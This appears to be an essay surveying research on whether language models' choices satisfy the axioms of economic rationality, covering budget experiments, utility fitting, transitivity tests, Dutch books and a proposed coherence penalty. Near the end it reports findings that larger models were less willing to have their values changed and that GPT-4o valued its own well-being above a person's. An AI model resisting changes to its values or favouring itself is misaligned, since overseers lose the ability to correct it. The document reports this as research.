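for every state s, where λ is the value of an extra dollar of budget in that round. Every price is therefore P(s)u′(x)/λ. When we multiply the price ratios, the probabilities cancel because the states balance, and the λs cancel because the rounds balance. What remains is a product of terms u′(xᵢ)/u′(yᵢ), none of which can be more than 1. Echenique and Saito also proved the converse, that some probability and some utility function of this kind explain any purchases that satisfy the axiom. There are infinitely many lists of pairs to consider, but a computer can still check the axiom efficiently.

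A weaker version compares payoffs only within the same state, and purchases satisfy it exactly when they fit a utility function that may vary with the state. The rain buyer satisfies this version, so she might, like Aumann's Mr. Smith, value money differently in different states. Aversion to ambiguity can't explain her purchases, because Echenique and Saito showed that the maxmin rule allows exactly the same purchases as expected utility when there are two states and two rounds.

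As of August 2026, Andrews knew of no study that had given a language model this test. Existing studies test parts of the theory separately, and doing well on one part doesn't guarantee doing well on the whole. Echenique, Imai and Saito (2019) found in *Decision Making under Uncertainty* that most people's choices fit some utility function but not subjective expected utility.

### GPT-3.5 on a budget

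*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of this kind. It tested GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 decisions, the model divided 100 points between two goods, whose prices changed from one decision to the next. The researchers repeated this 100 times for each of four pairs of goods and ran a parallel experiment with 347 Americans. The table gives average cost-efficiency scores, where 1 means that no choices contradicted each other.

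| The two goods | GPT-3.5 | People | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money now and in a month | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.997 | 0.967 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.999 | 0.963 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The rewording only changed "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit", which left the budgets unchanged. People's scores fell too, but by less. Chen and colleagues suspect that when the format was unfamiliar, the model fell back on phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split".

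The high scores in the first column were not guaranteed, since 99.9 percent of simulated buyers who chose at random violated GARP. But with only two goods, any circle of preferences contains a direct contradiction between two rounds, so the experiment could not reveal circles that appear only across three or more rounds, which are possible with more goods. The score can also rise while a person's preferences become less stable, as in a case that *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) describes.

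### Do larger models have more consistent preferences?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 models on 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed a model two outcomes, asked which it would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. They then gave each outcome x an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and fitted these numbers to the formula

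P(model picks x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are ½, for example, the model should pick x 84 percent of the time.

The formula predicted the choices of larger models better than those of smaller ones. In the largest models, preferences ran in a circle in fewer than 1 percent of sampled triples of outcomes. As models grew, the utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, also came closer to the average utility of its results. This held even when a model had to judge the chances itself, as with the winner of the 2028 presidential election. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time.

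These results are the best evidence so far for the prediction that capable systems become coherent, but the method makes some failures hard to see. Mazeika and colleagues treated decisive answers as a sign of completeness, although a model that can't compare two outcomes still has to answer "A" or "B". They also averaged over both orders of presentation, so a model that always answers "A" looks indifferent. (*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses "completeness" in a weaker sense still, as the probability that the model gives one of the permitted answers. A model that answered at random from the menu would score perfectly.)

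Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, argued that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of outcomes is too easy a test. A model that prefers a cleaner river to a new library should still prefer the river if it gets even cleaner. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika's outcomes and had another model write three better and three worse versions of each. They then had the tested model compare all seven versions, including the original, with 30 other outcomes, asking about each pair 20 times. A series of seven passes if the model never picks a better version less often than a worse one.

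| Version of GPT-5.4 | Series that pass, without reasoning | Series that pass, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

"Reasoning" here means that the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. This helped at every model size, but the largest version did worse than the middle-sized one with or without reasoning.

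The test is so strict that a whole series fails if a model picks one version in 10 of 20 trials and a slightly better version in 9. Some failures may also reflect incomparability. The person who can't choose between surgery and the violin might pick surgery today, and the violin tomorrow when surgery pays $10 more, without having circular preferences. The results therefore don't show that the models' values are chaotic. But a good fit on one list of outcomes is weaker evidence than it seemed about small variations on that list, and the results count against a simple link between model size and consistency.

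Two other studies from 2026 looked for a single ranking behind the models' choices. *Do large language models rank moral values?* gave five models 12 sets of moral dilemmas each. In 36 of the 60 pairings of model and set, a single ranking of moral principles fitted the model's majority choices, but in only 8 did the model follow its ranking at least 90% of the time. GPT-5.2 did best, with a ranking that fitted its majority choices in 10 of the 12 sets and that it followed at least 90% of the time in 6.

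*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tested *strong stochastic transitivity*. Under this condition, if a model usually picks x over y and y over z, it should pick x over z at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Every model violated the condition, even when the prompt and the order of the options stayed fixed, and no single ranking with the same random noise on every outcome could account for the violations. Mazeika's formula can account for some of them, because it lets the noise differ between outcomes. A simpler explanation, which the paper's title refers to, is that a model answers sometimes from one ranking and sometimes from another. It would then resemble the company board in Bales's example, where each director's preferences are consistent but the majority votes form a cycle.

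### Known risks and an unknown urn

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, wrote questions to test von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, counting completeness and transitivity separately. They found violations across several families of models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms more often, while models that answered without reasoning often failed basic requirements.

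They studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, more closely. With reasoning switched on, the model almost always took a gamble when the gamble's average payoff was higher than the sure amount and refused when it was lower. Unlike most people, it showed almost no aversion to risk or losses.

The model's choices were very different when the odds were unknown. Given a choice between a bet with a known one-half chance of winning and an otherwise similar bet with unknown odds, it nearly always took the known odds. This resembles how people choose between Ellsberg's two urns, but it violates P2 only if the model also prefers the urn with known odds when it bets on the other color. Even then, the preference might come from the many texts that describe Ellsberg's urns and how people usually choose. A problem with the same structure but new wording would be a better test.

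### Scoring forecasts without knowing the answers

Researchers have also tested models' probabilities. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Paleka and colleagues asked models to forecast logically related events, such as an event and its negation. They measured how much an adversary could be sure to gain from inconsistent forecasts, and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reasoned at length. Models with more consistent forecasts also tended to be more accurate. In the same year, Chadwick and colleagues built Dutch books against models with incoherent probabilities and money pumps against models with circular preferences, so these weaknesses can be exploited in practice.

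Andrews, an economist at MIT, proposed using such violations to score any model or as a penalty during training. Most training signals need a person's judgment or a known right answer, but violations of the axioms can be detected from the model's answers alone. Each test is based on an "if and only if" theorem, so if the answers pass, no further test of the same answers could show that they violate the standard of rationality being tested.

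For probabilities, Andrews uses de Finetti's theorem about Dutch books. Suppose a model gives these forecasts for tomorrow:

| Event | Stated probability | The bookmaker's trade in a $25 ticket | Money received or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain in Boston | 0.5 | buys | −$12.50 |
| Rain in New York | 0.4 | buys | −$10.00 |
| Rain in both | 0.3 | sells | +$7.50 |
| Rain in at least one | 0.7 | sells | +$17.50 |

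The bookmaker starts with a gain of $2.50. The payouts always cancel. If it rains only in Boston, for example, the bookmaker collects $25 on the first ticket and pays $25 on the last. The model therefore loses $2.50 per $100 of tickets whatever the weather.

To find the worst such loss for any set of forecasts, let pᵢ be the stated probability of event i, and let 1ᵢ(s) be 1 if the event happens in state s and 0 if it doesn't. The bookmaker chooses a stake bᵢ on each event, negative for a sale, to solve

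L = max over b of [min over s of Σ bᵢ(1ᵢ(s) − pᵢ)], with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1.

This is a *linear program*, a type of problem that computers solve quickly. L is also the smallest number for which we can make the forecasts coherent by moving each one by at most L. In the example, L is 0.025, and moving each forecast by that amount, to 0.525, 0.425, 0.275 and 0.675, makes them coherent. But the number of states can double with each new event, so the tester has to keep each group of events fairly small.

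Andrews grades how badly purchases violate Echenique and Saito's axiom by multiplying the larger payoff in each pair by a factor e of at most 1, and counting the pair only if that payoff is still larger. The score is the largest e at which the purchases pass. The rain buyer's pairs count only when e is above 2/3, since 6e must be more than 4 and 12e more than 8, so her score is 2/3 and her penalty is 1/3.

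A model could also earn a perfect score by spending the same amount on every ticket, whatever the question. Its purchases would fit expected utility perfectly, with equal probabilities and a logarithmic utility function, even if one ticket paid out when the sun rises tomorrow and the other when it doesn't. This example shows why the penalty would make a poor complete training objective, and Andrews doesn't offer it as one.

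### One agent or many

The axioms are conditions on one person's preferences, so we would expect contradictions if we pooled the choices of two sensible people. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) argues that we should evaluate a language model as a diverse population because it has learned from the writing of so many people. Andrews proposes giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for each batch of questions and requiring consistency only within that role. Rewording a question within the role should not change the answer.

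Assigning a model a role can change its choices. When Tak and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to act mildly afraid, it refused every gamble, though steering its emotions reduced its compliance with the axioms only modestly. The instruction mostly replaced one set of preferences with another. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, telling GPT-3.5 to act as an elderly person or a young child had no significant effect on its consistency.

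Whether to require consistency across roles depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know what a model values has no reason to treat a frightened character and a calm one as the same agent. But a shop that uses one model as both its buyer and its seller needs the two roles to be consistent. If a customer sells an item to the buyer for $12 and buys it back from the seller for $10, the shop loses $2, whether or not the two roles count as one agent.

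### Where the consistency comes from, and what it serves

The last section discussed the prediction that systems would become consistent because inconsistency is costly, but none of these studies showed a model changing its preferences after losing money. Mazeika and colleagues found that the utilities of larger models resemble one another, and suggested that overlapping training text is the cause. If so, a model could be consistent because it has learned what consistent people write, which would also explain why GPT-3.5 did so much worse when the wording of the prices changed. The gains from reasoning suggest another source of consistency. A model of any size is more likely to treat similar gambles alike if it writes out the average value of each one before choosing.

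Preferences that are consistent, from either source, can still be bad. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. The same model may deny valuing one country's people above another's when asked directly. Larger models were also less willing to have their values changed, as Omohundro had predicted, though most were more opposed to gaining power by force. These findings all come from answers to hypothetical questions, so we can't assume that a model would act on the same preferences.

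Mazeika and colleagues then retrained a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, which reduced its political bias, including in situations absent from the training. Their method changes the model's values, while a penalty like Andrews's would not change these exchange rates as long as they were consistent. Such a penalty would also leave consistent but inaccurate beliefs unchanged. For example, a forecaster who gives snow in Miami a probability of 0.9 every day, and no snow 0.1, has an L of zero. A week of weather reports would show that the forecast is wrong, but no such record can show that ten lives for one is the wrong exchange rate.
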